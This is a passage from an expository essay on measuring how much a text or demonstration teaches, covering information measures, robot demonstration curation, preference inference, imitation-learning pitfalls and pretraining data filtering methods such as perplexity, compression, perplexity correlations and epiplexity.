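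Understanding does seem to involve more than responding correctly, and this theory reflects that intuition. But it does little to help measure texts. A page has no experiences, so under this theory none of the test objects has any meaning of its own. Measuring what a reader gets from a page would require a causal map of the reader's brain, and Zaeemzadeh and Tononi acknowledge that comparing two such structures is difficult because they have so many components. Their conclusion about machines is also no more certain than their theory of consciousness.

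### Who chooses the purpose?

An obvious objection to measuring information by its use is that the number changes with the goal. A page of random text is worthless to a physics student, but two spies who need a secret key would prefer it to a textbook page, which an enemy could guess much more easily. Even for a fixed user and goal, there is more than one way to calculate the value. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* compares the most that a decision-maker would pay for information with the increase in expected utility it brings. For two departments of a company that share the same attitude to risk, these methods can give different answers about which department's information is more valuable. They are guaranteed to give the same answer only if the company is indifferent to risk.

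Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure also depends on the choice of timescale and viability function. A bird's memory of where it hid food matters over a year but hardly at all over an hour. Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that the scientist chooses the viability function, though they hope it may be possible to derive one objectively. Bartlett and colleagues, who include Kolchinsky, later wrote that the function emerges from the system's own dynamics rather than being imposed from outside. That is still more a hope than a method, since Sowinski and colleagues had to choose expected lifetime as the function themselves. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) extends the definition to information a system needs to achieve its goal, which brings back the assigned goals that Kolchinsky and Wolpert wanted to avoid.

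Survival is also a poor stand-in for understanding. The word "poison" on a bottle can save a life, but a course on distant galaxies probably has no effect on anyone's life expectancy, so by this measure everything in it would be meaningless. Kolchinsky and Wolpert argue that almost any other goal requires staying in existence. This is true, but the measure still doesn't count information that serves only those other goals. They also point out that a low-entropy system doesn't necessarily keep its identity, since a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy.

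Another problem is that nobody can list all of a text's future uses. Officers on sailing ships recorded the wind and weather to navigate, and climate scientists now use their logbooks to reconstruct past climates. Anyone calculating a logbook's value in 1800 would have left out this use. The million wind readings that were useless to the driver may also turn out to be valuable to somebody.

Defenders can reply that any useful measure has to specify a user. Frankel and Kamenica proved a theorem that supports this reply, though they don't use it for this purpose. It shows that a measure of information equals the value of news in some decision problem if and only if it meets three conditions. News that leaves beliefs unchanged must count as zero, news can never count as less than zero, and the order in which two pieces of news arrive must not affect their expected total. Kullback–Leibler divergence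 meets these conditions, and the matching measure of uncertainty is Shannon's entropy. One decision problem that produces both is choosing a code that keeps messages as short as possible, so the user is someone like Shannon's telegraph company.

For a yes-or-no question, Frankel and Kamenica show that entropy also combines the interests of many possible users, each of whom acts only if the probability of "yes" is above a different threshold r. Entropy is exactly the sum of what these users lose through uncertainty, with each threshold weighted by 1/(r(1 − r)). The weights are largest for users who would act on a tiny chance and users who need to be almost certain.

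This is a good answer to the complaint that the number changes with the goal, because a measure that looks neutral can also have a goal built into it. But the theorem assumes a reader who reasons perfectly, and it covers only measures that meet the three conditions. It also gives no reason to prefer survival to other goals. Adding up the value to many possible users might allow for unforeseen uses, but somebody would have to choose the weights, and the weights that produce entropy would again rank the random page highest.

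## Recordings and demonstrations of skilled behaviour

People can learn a skill from a recording of an expert, but the recording's size is a poor guide to how much skill it contains. Consider a film of a four-hour chess game between two grandmasters. High-definition video takes about 5 million bits a second, according to The New York Times (2024), so the film comes to about 72 billion bits. The list of moves takes about 400 bits and is all another player needs to replay the game. Almost everything else in the film is detail such as the light on the pieces and the players' clothes.

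### The bytes a young child sees

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, argues that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence. To support this, LeCun compares the data a language model gets with the data that reaches a young child's brain. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site, gives a recent version. A typical large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, which LeCun rounds to 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second:

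16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

The child has therefore seen about as much raw data as the model was trained on. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, a person would need about 400,000 years to read that much text.

*Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) records an older version of this comparison, in which the child took in 50 times as much data as the model. That version assumed about a tenth as much text as the newer one and ten times as many bytes per second from the eyes. Models now train on more text, but the figure for the eyes is lower only because the assumption changed.

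Now that the two totals are equal, LeCun's argument depends on what kind of data the child gets. Counting bytes doesn't support LeCun's claim that text covers a narrow, abstract slice of human knowledge and gives a model no solid intuition for physics, causes or space, though the claim may be right. LeCun also says that video is very redundant and that this helps a learner, because one part of a scene can be predicted from another, but a good compressor would remove the redundant bytes. JEPA, LeCun's design for learning from video, also ignores details that no model could predict, and Finzi and colleagues found that such details made up more than 99% of the information in small pictures.

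A comment on the LessWrong post *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* objects that any such comparison should include blind and deafblind people. They take in far less sensory data, yet this seems to matter little except in tasks that depend directly on the missing sense. In IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, LeCun answers that blind children learn through touch. Touch would need its own estimate, because the figure of 2 megabytes a second covers only vision. The LessWrong comment also notes that leading models train on images too, which LeCun's total for the model leaves out.

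Counting words gives a very different result. Frank (2023) estimates that a child in a home with little speech hears about 6 million words by the age of five, millions of times fewer than a large model reads. Such a child can still learn the rules of a new board game, while the language models of 2023 produced incoherent text when trained on a similar number of words. LeCun's comparison offers one explanation, that the child gets the rest of the data through sight, but the abilities of blind children suggest that this is at most part of the answer.

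### Ten bits a second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (*Neuron*, January 2025), Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate from what people do, rather than what they see, that human behaviour conveys information at about 10 bits a second. For example, a fast typist copies 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English carries about 1 bit per character by Shannon's estimate, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second.

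Their general formula compares a person's possible actions A with the context C, which includes the task and everything the person has done so far:

information = H(A) − H(A given C)

If the typist makes no mistakes, the context determines every keystroke, so the second term is zero and the information equals the entropy of the keystrokes. Small differences in how hard the typist hits a key don't count, because they don't change the text.

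Typing might be slow only because fingers are slow, so Zheng and Meister also looked at feats of perception and memory. In blindfolded speedcubing, for example, a player studies a Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so the player has to take in about 65 bits.

| Activity | Calculation | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits in 300 seconds | 4.9 |
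| Typing English | 10 characters a second, 1 bit each | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |

Some of their other figures are higher, including 28 to 45 bits a second for reading and 39 for speech. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific* (2025) cites the same 39 bits a second for speech at the level of sounds, but only about 13 at the level of words. The rate therefore depends on which differences the observer counts.

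The main criticism of Zheng and Meister is that they left out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, told The New York Times that including these would give a "vastly higher bit rate", though he agreed with them about conscious tasks. Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, calculates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits a second, from 14 groups of joints with 10 positions each, sampled 10 times a second. This must be too high for such a coarse description, because it treats every joint and every moment as independent. A knee and an ankle usually move together, and a tenth of a second later both are close to where they were. But a finer description of the body could easily raise the figure again.

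Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts the estimate of 10 bits a second as a measure of the rate at which people make high-level choices. A skilled cuber may decide only a few times a second which face to turn, while the details of each turn depend on practised movements, the sense of touch and the mechanism of the cube. On this reading, carrying out the choices involves far more information than making them.

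The same four years of childhood can therefore come to almost any total:

| What one counts | Bits per second | Total over 16,000 waking hours |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity of the colour-sensing cells in one eye | 1.6 billion | 11,500 terabytes |
| Capacity of one optic nerve | at most 100 million | at most 720 terabytes |
| LeCun's figure for vision | 16 million | 115 terabytes |
| Zheng and Meister's figure for behaviour | 10 | 72 megabytes |

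Zheng and Meister think the last row is close to what a person can learn. A century of learning at 10 bits a second, without sleep, comes to less than 4 gigabytes. One objection is that people also learn unconsciously from what they see. Zheng and Meister reply with an experiment on kittens that grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. The kittens' brains adapted to edges within a 40-degree range instead of the full 180 degrees, which amounts to only log2(180/40), or about 2 bits. But that calculation covers a single statistic and doesn't limit what a child learns by watching things fall, roll and break, so the disagreement with LeCun remains open.

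The rate at which a person's actions produce information doesn't measure intelligence. A physicist who writes 500 words of a textbook in an eight-hour day produces less than a tenth of a bit a second, while the typist who copies them produces 10. A grandmaster who makes 40 moves in two hours produces at most 0.03 bits a second, compared with about 7 for a top Tetris player. The physicist and the grandmaster spend most of their time on thoughts that never become actions, and the rate is calculated only from actions.

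### The bits in a chess game

By some estimates, the average number of legal moves in a chess position is closer to 35 than 30, which raises the figure for a game of 80 random moves to about 410 bits. A strong reader who typically gives a master's next move a probability of one in four needs only 2 bits per move, or 160 bits for the whole game.

Now suppose that a player always finds the single best move. The position then determines the move completely:

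H(move given position) = 0

Someone who knows the position and how this player chooses learns nothing from the move. All of the player's skill lies in the rule that leads from positions to moves, but the conditional entropy of the move given the position is zero for any deterministic rule, including one that always picks the first legal move in alphabetical order.

The moves can still surprise a beginner, who doesn't know the rule, but one game can reveal only so much. If the player makes 40 moves from 35 options each, the record can distinguish at most 35^40, or about 2^205, ways of playing. A complete way of playing specifies a move for every possible position, and there are vastly more than 40 positions. Filming the game in higher resolution wouldn't show what the player would do in positions that didn't come up, so the beginner can learn about those only by assuming that good moves follow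 general patterns.

### Choosing demonstrations for robots

Judging recordings has become a practical problem in robotics. Engineers often train robots on demonstrations, which are recordings of people performing a task by remote control, and a bad demonstration can make a robot perform worse. The DROID collection contains 76,000 demonstrations from 13 institutions, but the developers of the robot model OpenVLA reduced DROID's share of their training data because it made the model worse.

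Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, score demonstrations by the mutual information between situations S and actions A:

I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A given S)

The first term rewards variety in the actions and the second penalises unpredictability. Take a driver who meets red and green lights equally often. If the driver stops at red and goes at green, H(A) is 1 bit and H(A given S) is zero, so the score is 1 bit. A driver who always goes scores zero because the actions never vary. A driver who tosses a coin at each light also scores zero, because the light does not affect the action.

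A robot's cameras and joints produce too many numbers for a direct calculation. Hejna and colleagues first train neural networks to compress each situation and each short sequence of actions into a few numbers. For each moment in the data, they find its nearest neighbours, the moments most similar in both situation and action. Finally, they count how many moments are equally close in situation alone, and how many in action alone. The score falls if the demonstrators were inconsistent, with many moments having similar situations but different actions, or if the same action occurs in many different situations. A demonstration's score is the average over all its moments.

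They tested the method on three kinds of data that people had already graded for quality. The first came from a simulation in which operators of varying skill lifted a cube, moved a can or placed a nut on a peg, with 300 demonstrations per task. The second came from a real robot arm that put a pen in a cup or dishes in a rack. Half of those 140 demonstrations were deliberately poor, with dropped objects, roundabout paths or jerky movements. In the third, novices used a two-armed robot to pick sweets out of bins.

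The scores agreed well with the human grades, and for the dish rack they separated good from bad demonstrations perfectly. In the simulation, Hejna and colleagues also trained robots on the selected demonstrations and ran 600 trials of each. Selection raised performance on the can task by more than 10% compared with training on all the data. On the nut task, theirs was the only method that did better than training on all the data.

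The tests on real robots were much smaller, with 10 or 15 trials each. Training on the best-scoring half of the data beat training on a random half, but for the pen task, using all the data worked slightly better than using either half. Hejna and colleagues suggest that this harder task needed more data, even if some of it was poor.

The most important moments don't always score highest. In good demonstrations of the nut task, the score was high while the arm moved freely and lowest when the gripper closed on the nut, because the exact moment of closing is hard to predict. A program that kept only the best-scoring moments would throw away the grasp, so Hejna and colleagues score whole demonstrations. A long pause can raise the score even though the robot does nothing, because pauses are very predictable, so the researchers recommend removing them first.

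### A player who always picks the worst move

A driver who goes at red and stops at green also scores 1 bit, because swapping each action for another by a fixed one-to-one rule leaves the score unchanged. The relabelling argument thus applies to actions as well as sentences.

A chess player who always picks the worst legal move can likewise score as high as one who always picks the best. Both players' moves are perfectly predictable from the position, so their scores are equal if their moves are equally varied. A master who varies openings to be less predictable would score lower than either.

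Hejna and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that every demonstration succeeds at its task. Somebody has to check this first, which requires knowing the task. The deliberately poor demonstrations in their tests were easier to detect because they were clumsy, and clumsy behaviour is usually inconsistent.

The score also depends on the rest of the collection. A few worst-move games among thousands of masters' games would score badly, because the masters would have chosen different moves in similar positions. In a collection made up mostly of worst-move games, the masters' play would look inconsistent instead. The score therefore favours agreement with the majority, which is a sign of skill only if most of the demonstrators are skilled.

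### Reasons, rejected options and goals

Part of what makes an expert's actions hard to predict may be missing from the recording. Hejna and colleagues describe an operator who can see an object that is hidden from the robot's camera. If Z stands for what only the operator knows, then

H(A given S) ≥ I(A; Z given S)

The influence of Z on the actions sets a lower limit on how unpredictable they are. In chess, Z could be the tournament standings, which a list of moves leaves out. A grandmaster who needs only a draw may turn down a promising attack, and a student who sees only the moves might conclude that the attack was unsound.

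The record also contains only the move the player made. A student can list the other 34 legal moves from the rules, but not which of them the player considered or why the player rejected them. Annotators try to explain this in chess books, and a good comment on one move may teach a student more than the next ten moves.

Goals are even harder to recover than reasons. If an adult quickly loses a game to a child, the adult may be a weak player or may have wanted the child to win. More games would help settle this if we could assume the adult plays well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can learn without any such assumption.

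A person can be modelled as a goal R, which gives a value to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns goals into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). Any goal is compatible with any behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the goal and produces that behaviour.

One might hope that the simplest explanation is the right one, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity doesn't help. Let −R be the opposite goal, and let −p be the planner that treats every goal as if it were its opposite. The two reversals cancel out:

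−p(−R) = p(R)

A grandmaster who wants to win and plays well makes the same moves as one who wants to lose and gets every decision backwards. The second explanation of those moves is only a few symbols longer than the first, so the two have almost the same Kolmogorov complexity.

Other explanations of a person's behaviour are simpler than the true one. One is that the person has no goals and follows fixed habits. Another is that they want to do exactly what they do and succeed perfectly. Both are about as short as a description of the behaviour itself, and no explanation can be much shorter than that. A realistic explanation also has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is. In one experiment, having people think about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for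 wine. A full account of someone's goals would have to include many facts like these.

More recordings can't solve the problem, because it remains even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. The person's own explanations can't solve it either, since speaking is also behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann consider several replies. One is to choose a programming language in which the true explanation is a single symbol, but whoever chose it would already have to know the explanation. Another is to treat apparent mistakes as the best use of limited thinking time in the environment where humans evolved. They think this would be extremely difficult in practice and would confuse people's goals with evolution's.

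Yet people judge each other's goals every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are sensible and which mistakes are reasonable. They call these "normative assumptions" and hope that a small set will be enough to infer people's goals. They mention one early attempt in which a program starts by assuming that people are roughly rational, then adjusts for their systematic errors.

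The weak assumption that people get what they want more often than the opposite is enough to conclude that the grandmaster almost certainly wants to win. It isn't enough to settle finer questions, such as whether a player who never sacrifices a queen dislikes the risk or fails to see the opportunities. Someone who wants to help that player needs to know which.

### Imitators that learn the wrong cause

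A program can imitate an expert without working out the expert's goals. In the simplest kind of imitation learning, it trains on recordings to predict the expert's next action, much as a language model trains to predict the next token. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan et al., 2019) showed that the program may mistakenly rely on something that accompanies the expert's action in the recordings but doesn't cause it.

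Suppose a recording with 10 frames a second shows a driver waiting 30 seconds at a red light and then moving off. A program that always repeats the previous action will be right in 299 of the 300 frames. If it controls the car, it will never move off, because it has learned nothing about traffic lights. As in the murder mystery, the part that takes skill hardly affects the loss. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) say that the program typically has a low error on recorded data but performs badly when it has to act.

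As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues proposed training a program that could work with many guesses about which features cause the expert's actions, then testing those guesses by acting. They tried this only in simplified settings. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) dealt with the specific habit of repeating the previous action, using a method that needs only recordings. Pfrommer and colleagues instead varied the starting conditions to find out which features the program could safely ignore, and tested this on two simple control tasks.

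*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) reports that each form of the problem has so far needed its own fix, and that nobody has shown that a fix for one form works for another. Some robots' actions depend on the camera's viewpoint and not on the instructions they are given. The behaviour of many vision-language models hardly changes when an instruction is reworded. In one design the paper analyses, copying an input reproduces part of the expert's action exactly, so no amount of extra data would discourage the shortcut.

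Some researchers blame a different problem, covariate shift. A program's small errors take it into situations the expert never encountered, so the recordings contain no examples of what to do there. A method called DAgger helps with both problems. The program acts, and an expert then gives the right action for each situation it reached. This works because the expert supplies answers that were not in the recordings, but it requires someone with the skill to be available throughout training.

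## Which measures pick out the text that teaches most

People who train language models face much the same problem as people who train robots, because they have to decide which web pages to keep. One copy of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, contains 240 trillion tokens, and a popular filtered version called DCLM-Baseline keeps only about 3.8 trillion of them.

Training is therefore a practical test of the measures. If a measure captures how much a text can teach, a model trained on the best-scoring pages should do better than an identical model trained on the same amount of randomly chosen text. The result also depends heavily on how we grade the trained models.

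### Easy, middling and hard pages

Perplexity is the simplest score to try. In *Perplexed by Perplexity* (2024), Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues trained a small reference model with 125 million parameters and used it to measure the perplexity of every document in a large collection. They then made three training sets, each containing half the collection: the documents with the lowest perplexity, those nearest the median, and those with the highest. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on each set and tested it on 33 sets of questions, scored so that random guessing gets 0 and a perfect result gets 100.

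They did this for two collections. The Pile mixes 22 sources, including scientific papers and computer code, and only about 16% of it is general web text. Dolma is 81% web pages.

| Documents kept | Score, the Pile | Score, Dolma |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 13.73 | 13.84 |
| Lowest perplexity | 9.56 | 12.96 |
| Middle perplexity | 13.50 | 15.35 |
| Highest perplexity | 15.62 | 14.52 |

Easy text was the worst choice in both collections. Hard text was best for the Pile, and medium-difficulty text was best for Dolma. Training on the middle half of the Pile by difficulty was slightly worse than training with no selection. The best filter for each collection still helped models with 3 billion parameters, by 2.04 points on the Pile and 0.59 on Dolma.

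Part of the gain on the Pile may have come from a mix of text that suited the test questions better, rather than from difficulty. Keeping the hard half nearly doubled the share of general web text and cut the shares of code and scientific papers by at least two-thirds. On problems in arithmetic, logic and algorithms, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 4.88 without selection and only 2.91 with it.

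The random page and the encrypted page would have the highest perplexity, so a filter that keeps the higher-perplexity half would keep both. Such a filter probably worked for Ankner and colleagues because simple rules had already removed some of the junk from their collections. *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) describes other developers doing the opposite and discarding pages with high perplexity. Both practices can make sense because they use different reference models. A model trained on carefully chosen text gives a high perplexity to anything unlike that text. Ankner and colleagues trained theirs on a sample of the same collection they were filtering, so perplexity was closer to a measure of difficulty.

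In *When Less is More*, an earlier study of web text, Marion, Üstün and colleagues (2023) got good results from documents in the middle range of difficulty and poor ones from the easiest. They used reference models of up to 52 billion parameters, and the larger ones chose better text. But they graded the finished models by perplexity, which can mislead. The model that Ankner and colleagues trained on the hard half of the Pile answered more questions correctly than the model trained without selection, yet its perplexity on unseen Pile text was worse, 8.51 against 7.83.

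### Scoring text with a file compressor

A file compressor takes much less computation to run than a language model. In *Entropy Law*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2024) divide the original size of a set of texts by its compressed size, so repetitive sets get high ratios. They argue that models learn more from sets with low ratios, as long as the quality and consistency of the text stay the same.

Yin and colleagues' selection method, ZIP, is for fine-tuning, the later stage of training that uses examples of instructions and good answers. ZIP first picks the examples that compress least on their own, then narrows these to the ones that add least repetition to the set chosen so far. From those it builds a new batch one example at a time, each time adding the one that keeps the batch least compressible. It checks whole sets because several excellent examples may all teach the same thing. They report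 that ZIP beat several methods that rate each example separately, with more than one base model.

The condition about quality is essential. In Greene's tests, gzip compressed news articles about 2.6 times and *Finnegans Wake* about 2.2 times. It could hardly compress the random page more than 1.7 times, since each of its 27 equally likely characters needs 4.755 bits and is stored in 8. A filter based only on this ratio would therefore rank Joyce above the news and random letters above both. The ratio is a sensible way to avoid repetition after another method has removed the noise.

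Pandey (2024), in *gzip Predicts Data-dependent Scaling Laws*, used the same compressor to answer a different question. A developer with a fixed computing budget can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. Pandey generated six artificial languages from random grammars of increasing complexity, trained models of up to 1.4 billion parameters on them, and fitted a standard formula to the results:

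loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants for each language. The best use of extra computing was mainly to enlarge the model when gzip could shrink a language to about a tenth of its size, and mainly to train on more text when gzip could shrink it only to about 60%. Computer code compresses better than English, and Pandey roughly estimated that allowing for this could have saved 24% of the computing used to train StarCoder, a model for writing code.

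The fits are unreliable, though. E is the loss that an infinitely large model trained on unlimited text would still have, so it can't be negative, but it is negative in four of the five fits Pandey lists, including one where it is −1,693. Even a reliable version of the formula would help a developer decide how much text to use, but not which text to choose.

### Websites that better models predict better

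Models with a lower loss on web text tend to do better on benchmarks, but the connection is closer for some websites than for others. Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024), in *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, used this to choose text without training any models to do the choosing. They took 90 public language models and measured how many bits per byte each one needed for pages from 9,841 websites. They then looked at every pair of models, and asked whether the one with the better benchmark result was also better at predicting a given site:

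score of a site = sum over all pairs of (rank of the better model − rank of the worse model)

The 90 models are ranked by how well they predict that site, with the best predictor ranked highest. Thrush and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise pages like those on the top-scoring sites, and used it to select 3.2 billion tokens to train a model with 160 million parameters.

One study ranked several ways of choosing text by their results on eight benchmarks, with 1 as the best rank. Its proposed method had an average rank of 1.75, against 3.75 for no selection. The best existing hand-designed filter also averaged 3.75 with its usual restriction to English. Four of the benchmarks were in other languages, and matching the text's language to each benchmark improved the filter's average rank to 1.375.

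Thrush and colleagues then announced in advance a second round of experiments, with models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and a combined score from 22 benchmarks. Their method beat the hand-designed filter when both started from raw web text, and its advantage grew with model size. It gave no benefit on text that was already heavily filtered. Nearly all the sites left in that collection had similar scores, so the method had little basis for choosing among them.

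This is the only low-compute score that handles noise well. Every competent model does equally badly on the random page, so better models have no advantage and the page scores close to zero. But the negated page would probably score about as well as the original.

However, the score also depends on the 90 models used and on the target benchmark. For example, French sites score high when the benchmark is in French but not when it is in English.

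### Textbooks written for a model

Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft tried a more direct approach in *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023). They trained phi-1, a model for writing code with 1.3 billion parameters, on 7 billion tokens of "textbook quality" material, some selected from the web and some written by GPT-3.5. The model went through this material about eight times, then trained on fewer than 200 million tokens of exercises.

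Phi-1 solved 50.6% of the problems in HumanEval and 55.5% of those in MBPP, two tests of short Python programs. These were among the best results of the time, although competing models were much larger and had trained on far more text. According to *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection*, the developers of the phi models had language models rate text for its "educational value". The developers used no information measure to get phi-1's results.

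The short programming exercises in phi-1's training text are very close in form to the test problems, so they may have improved its test score more than its general programming ability. Some may even nearly duplicate test problems. Outsiders can't easily rule this out, because Gunasekar and colleagues kept some details of how they generated the text private. GPT-3.5 also wrote part of the material, which passed on some of what it had learned from a much larger collection, so 7 billion tokens understates the text behind phi-1. Thrush and colleagues found that their method, which predicts benchmark results from the loss on web pages, worked less well for phi models. This could be because the training text resembled the tests, but it could also happen with any model trained on unusual text.

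Researchers still use language models to pick out educational pages. *TBDFiltering* (2026) describes Gemma 3 models trained from scratch on 172 billion tokens of web text. Models trained on pages that a language model had judged high-quality did significantly better on eight tasks than models trained on random pages. The method also did better than FineWeb-Edu, an earlier filter for educational pages, but the two used different language models to judge pages, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

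A version that needs less computation uses a small classifier trained to distinguish a set of good documents from ordinary web pages. Saada and colleagues (2025) studied such filters in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, summarise the result as showing that a filter like this may raise benchmark scores without making the model any better at predicting the good documents. This would be odd if the filter found more text like those documents, but much less odd if it mainly removed poor text.

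Ratings by a language model seem to work better in practice than most formulas. But they don't explain what makes a page instructive, because the model has already learned from trillions of words and nobody can write down the standard it applies.

### Choosing text by its epiplexity

It is clearer why epiplexity, the size of the best model that a limited reader can use, might pick out the text that teaches most. A model that stores more structure from its training text should have more to reuse on new tasks. Finzi and colleagues found some support for this in a text selection method, Adaptive Data Optimization (ADO), whose designers did not have epiplexity in mind. ADO tracks the loss on each source of text during training and takes more from the sources where the loss is falling fastest.

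In the original experiments, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 125 billion tokens from the Pile, did better with ADO than with ordinary sampling on seven tasks and on two other collections of text. Finzi and colleagues estimated from the loss curves of both runs that ADO had selected text with more epiplexity. This is encouraging, but it compares only two ways of choosing text.

In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su and colleagues found a reason to doubt the Pile as a test of selection methods. The Pile's largest source is a set of web pages, which makes up 41% of the version they used. A 124-million-parameter model trained only on those pages beat the model trained with ADO. A selection method can therefore look good on the Pile just by taking more web pages, which may also explain the perplexity filter's result.

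They then moved to the Common Pile, whose 30 sources are closer in size. There they tested a method that estimates how much epiplexity each source would add and samples from the sources accordingly. They trained each model on 15 billion tokens. The table gives the average accuracy on ten tasks over three runs.

| Selection method | 124 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 42.2% |
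| ADO | 39.4% | 42.8% |
| Estimated gain in epiplexity | 39.5% | 43.3% |

For the smaller model, choosing by epiplexity was no better than ADO. For the larger one it was half a point better, a small gain but more than the variation between runs. Su and colleagues also trained a separate model on each of the Pile's five largest sources and found that higher epiplexity went with better results, with a correlation of 0.88. That correlation is based on only five points and barely reached the usual threshold for significance.

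The researchers got more striking results when they used epiplexity to guide the generation of new text. One copy of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, generated text to train a second copy, and the researchers tried different rewards for the first. When they rewarded predictable text, nearly half of the four-token sequences in the output were repeats. When they rewarded only the second copy's improvement on the latest batch, the output drifted towards noise. Rewarding improvement across all the text generated so far, which approximates epiplexity, avoided both extremes, although the text was still much less natural than real web pages.

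The learners differed much less. After fine-tuning on seven language tasks, the learner with the epiplexity reward averaged 76.7. Those with the other rewards averaged 75.9 and 76.3, and one whose writer had received no training averaged 76.0. Su and colleagues acknowledge that these gaps are small compared with the variation between runs. All four learners did better than the original GPT-2, which averaged 73.9. Mixing generated text with real web text gave better results than using either alone, whether the generated text made up a quarter or half of the total.

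### Practice on brackets and cellular automata

If reusable structure is what matters, even meaningless text might teach something. In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* (2024), Zhang and colleagues trained networks on the output of elementary cellular automata and then on other tasks. According to Finzi and colleagues' summary, the networks gained most from the complex rules, which include rule 54, and less from the simple or chaotic ones. Rule 54 was also the one with high epiplexity in Finzi and colleagues' own experiments.

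More recent work has tested this on language. *PRECOCIAL* (Gu, Payani and Ellis, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which a model with 1 billion parameters needed 33% fewer tokens to reach the same loss after first practising on artificial formal languages, such as strings of nested brackets. It also cites a 2026 study in which models that had practised on other program-generated data reached the usual loss with 55% to 86% of the original data. A plausible reason is that matching brackets requires a network to remember what is still open, which is also useful for long sentences and code.

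People had designed the programs that generated all this practice data. Gu and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, rewrite such a program repeatedly, and they kept a new version only if networks trained on its output went on to learn real text better. The output consisted of abstract symbols, and an automatic check rejected any program that used English words. Gu and colleagues also estimated the epiplexity of each program's output. The table shows the results for Wikipedia articles, with epiplexity in nats per token summed over the training steps.

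| Source of the practice data | Epiplexity | Loss remaining on the practice data | Later perplexity on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| No practice | – | – | 5.60 |
| Published generators | 843 | 0.86 | 5.69 |
| Hand-written program | 1,115 | 0.99 | 5.47 |
| Language model's first program | 1,427 | 0.98 | 5.46 |
| Program after ten rounds of search | 1,505 | 0.94 | 5.28 |

Across 26 programs, higher epiplexity went with lower perplexity on Wikipedia (rank correlation −0.64). The loss remaining on the practice data had almost no correlation with that perplexity (−0.08). This is probably the best evidence so far that separating structure from noise helps to identify useful training data. Epiplexity was worse at fine distinctions. In two of the three searches, the program from halfway through had more epiplexity than the final one, although the final programs gave slightly better results on average.

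Practice with the published generators left the networks slightly worse at predicting Wikipedia than no practice. Where practice did help, it mostly gave the networks a head start, and the benefit shrank as they trained for longer on real text. After 2,000 steps, the best program led the alternatives by 0.78 to 1.55 in perplexity, and after 20,000 steps by no more than 0.14.

The networks had only 690,000 parameters and predicted English very poorly. Their perplexity of 5.28 per byte is about 2.4 bits, hardly better than the 2.47 that zstd needed for Greene's news articles. Still, a program chosen for how well it prepared networks to plan the stacking of blocks prepared them for Wikipedia about as well as a program chosen for Wikipedia. This is hard to explain unless some of the structure is general.

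### When the best filter is no filter

All these methods assume that some pages are better than others for a given model. Mohri and colleagues tested whether this is still true when computing power is plentiful. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and applied five standard filters, which kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of it. They trained models of different sizes on each version, for as many passes through the data as helped, and measured the loss on three cleaner collections, including one of educational web pages.

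A model with 15 million parameters did better when trained on text from four of the five filters than on the raw sample. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the raw sample beat every filter after enough training. The pages were the same in both cases, so their value for training depended on the size of the model.

This is partly because the strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, and a large model learns little by reading those hundreds of times. But Mohri and colleagues also compared the raw text with one of the filters on samples of up to 10 billion tokens, and saw the same pattern whenever the models were large enough. They estimate that for the whole of Common Crawl, training on unfiltered text would be best at around 10^30 arithmetic operations. That is about 100,000 times the number used to train the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, so filters will be useful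 for some time.

They also added junk on purpose. One kind was 10,000 invented words in random order, which harmed small models but had less effect as models grew. The other was real web pages with the words of each page shuffled. A model with 330 million parameters performed better with these pages than without them, even when they outnumbered ordinary pages several times over. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a model can still learn that "France" and "Paris" are connected because the two words appear together on the shuffled page.

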